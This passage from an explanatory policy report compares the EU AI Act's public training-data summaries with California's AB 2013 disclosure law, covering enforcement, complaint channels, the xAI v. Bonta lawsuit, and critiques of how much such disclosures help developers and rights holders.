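The AI Office sent vendors its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents vendors, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects vendors to have their documents ready. Wilson Sonsini points out that a vendor can be fined just for ignoring such a request or answering it inaccurately. But the office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance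 dialogues", and in early December AIAL described it as still investigating whether the summaries comply. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism of the Commission over the pace and resources of its enforcement.

Vendors may also be able to delay publishing summaries. They have until August 2, 2027 to publish them for models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that a vendor could keep the later deadline for a new version by presenting it as an update to an old model. The large vendors have published summaries for many of their newer versions, so this has happened less than it could have.

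According to the trade publication PPC Land, developers that build on another company's general-purpose model have been able to file complaints about the vendor through a dedicated channel since the summer of 2026. A developer can complain that the vendor has not supplied the information it owes under Article 53(1)(b), or has not published a proper summary. The complaint must explain why the developer qualifies and give enough detail for the Commission to assess it.

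Complainants using this channel must give their names, and the accused vendor can see the file when it defends itself. The Commission keeps their personal data for ten years after the case closes. A small company whose product runs on one vendor's model would be accusing a supplier that can raise its prices or end its contract. A separate channel accepts anonymous reports, but only from people professionally connected to vendors, such as employees. Developers may therefore complain less often than they have reason to, so a low number of complaints would be poor evidence that vendors are supplying the required information.

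### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to generative AI systems offered to Californians since January 2022. Vendors must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It has to cover twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the data serves the system's purpose;
3. the number of data points, which can be a range or an estimate;
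4. the types of data;
5. whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of it;
6. whether the vendor bought or licensed it;
7. whether it contains personal information;
8. whether it contains aggregate information about consumers;
9. how the vendor cleaned or processed it, and why;
10. when the data was collected;
11. when the vendor first used it;
12. whether the vendor used synthetic data.

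The stated aim of California's AB 2013 is to let consumers compare competing AI systems and judge how far to trust them, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). This aim is closer to what a developer needs than the EU's emphasis on rights. However, the law covers only generative AI, so it doesn't apply to a service that only labels images.

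Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, trace how the legislature weakened the bill. The bill first required "a description" of the datasets. After objections about trade secrets and feasibility, lawmakers changed this to "a high-level summary", allowed ranges for the amount of data, and limited the bill to generative AI. As PYMNTS notes, the final law does not define how much detail is enough. It also has no template.

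The first filings varied in detail. OpenAI wrote briefly that it used public data, partner data, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative products, from advertising to YouTube to Gemini, and acknowledged that the data may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every topic. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three filings was specific enough to protect anyone's rights or to change how vendors train models. A developer choosing among the three vendors could not use these statements to tell whose model was trained on more tax law.

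Enforcement is also weaker than in the EU. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, so the state's attorney general would probably have to use California's general law on unfair competition. Penalties under that law are up to $2,500 per violation, and the total would depend on how a court counted violations. Private parties can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they can't collect penalties. Shen and colleagues think a vendor might rationally break the disclosure law if full compliance would expose it to larger copyright or privacy claims.

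### xAI v. Bonta

On December 29, 2025, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block AB 2013, which took effect three days later. The company argued that the law takes its trade secrets, forces it to speak and is too vague.

The trade-secret argument rests on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government from taking private property without compensation. The Supreme Court has accepted that a trade secret can be property. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that much depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect secrecy when it developed the information. This helps xAI, because AB 2013 covers models released before the law existed. But xAI must also show that the law forces it to reveal something valuable, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent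 difficulty.

The free-speech dispute is about how strictly courts should examine compulsory disclosures. Courts generally allow the government to require commercial statements that are "purely factual and non-controversial". xAI wants to limit this rule to disclosures that prevent misleading advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. It also suggested that AB 2013 touches on a political controversy, because concern about biased AI was among the reasons for the law. Sokhansanj replies that the law's text does not require vendors to report on bias. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, sides with California in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) and argues that accurate information about commercial products helps the public make informed decisions.

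On March 4, 2026, the federal district court refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its three arguments, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its opening brief in May, and the Knight Institute and other outside groups planned or filed briefs supporting California in July. The appeal was still pending in late October.

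If xAI won on free speech grounds, the ruling could also affect other disclosure laws for AI, finance and health, which rely on the same rule. A co-author of a brief supporting California argues in Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that any federal transparency law would probably face the same challenge.

The case is also awkward for supporters of the law. The best answer to the trade-secret claim is that vendors can comply with a few general sentences, but these do little for consumers or developers. If California demanded enough detail to show which subjects the data covered, xAI's claim would become stronger. xAI has published EU summaries for two Grok models, both graded C or C+ for transparency. It can evidently describe its data in general terms, though it may have revealed more than it wanted to in order to avoid a large EU fine.

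### Who benefits from the summaries

The AI Act presents the EU summaries as a way to help people with "legitimate interests", such as copyright holders, enforce their rights. Developers are not the main audience, which explains why the template covers opt-outs and illegal content but not the kinds of question the model answers badly.

Rights holders find the laws inadequate too. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes a European Parliament report that calls for an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training, and for similar disclosure when a model retrieves works to answer a question. None of the measures the paper reviews would require vendors to show how much a particular work influenced a model's output. Such a requirement could also help developers trace a wrong answer to its source.

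*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that even a longer list would leave out the decisions that shaped the data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run their own crawlers, but outsiders don't know how they choose which pages to collect. Earlier research found that such choices can favour older, much-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Two vendors could therefore list the same sites but have collected very different pages from them. Orr also thinks that documentation tends to turn improvised choices into a tidy account, which makes them look inevitable.

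The AI Act requires vendors to record how they obtained, selected and annotated their data, which is also the subject of a question in *MÖVE*, the evaluation for the German public sector. This information goes in the technical documentation that authorities can request, not in the public summary. The AI Office may therefore learn why a vendor chose its data, but developers don't get this information.

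Shen and colleagues identify three gaps in disclosure laws. The required disclosures are often too limited for the law's stated purpose, regulators can seldom check whether they are true, and readers may be unable to act on them. For the first gap, Shen and colleagues match each purpose to the access it would require. A tester checking whether a benchmark was in the training data needs to be able to submit a text and learn whether the data contains it. An auditor judging whether the data represents a group of people or a subject needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. Neither law requires vendors to provide any of this access.

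A developer could learn much more from a random sample of the training data than from a size band. If an auditor drew 10,000 documents at random and ten concerned Welsh law, the true share would probably lie between 0.05% and 0.18%. In a dataset of 1 billion documents, that would be roughly 500,000 to 1.8 million. The auditor would need access to the whole dataset to be sure the sample was random, but the vendor could publish the percentage without publishing the documents. Even this figure would not show how well the model answers questions about Welsh law, since a vendor can give rare material more weight in training.

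Disclosures are hard to check even for simpler products. Shen and colleagues compare training summaries with food labels, which partly inspired the summaries. In random samples from 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products had inaccurate labels for vitamin A and C content, and regulators later stopped random checks. Training summaries are harder to check because nobody can recover the full list of training data from a finished model, whereas a laboratory can measure the vitamins in food. Maynard notes that when a vendor answers "no" to using crawled or user data, no outsider confirms that the answer is accurate.

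Defenders reply that a modest disclosure is better than none and can be improved. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template only as a "common minimal baseline". In March 2026, Tech Policy Press called the summaries the best available chance to see what data vendors use to train their leading models, despite the template's significant shortcomings.

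The argument is stronger for the EU than for California. Because EU vendors answer the same questions, AIAL could grade 64 summaries by one method and show that Pleias discloses details that OpenAI omits. California's filings have no common form, so anyone comparing them would first have to work out which sentences address which of the twelve topics. Despite their criticism, Shen and colleagues recommend a standard format and a central website, and want laws to support journalists, researchers and other groups that can interpret the documents for everyone else. A developer is unlikely to read 80 summaries, but could look up two models on AIAL's list in a minute and then read the section on public datasets before choosing a test.
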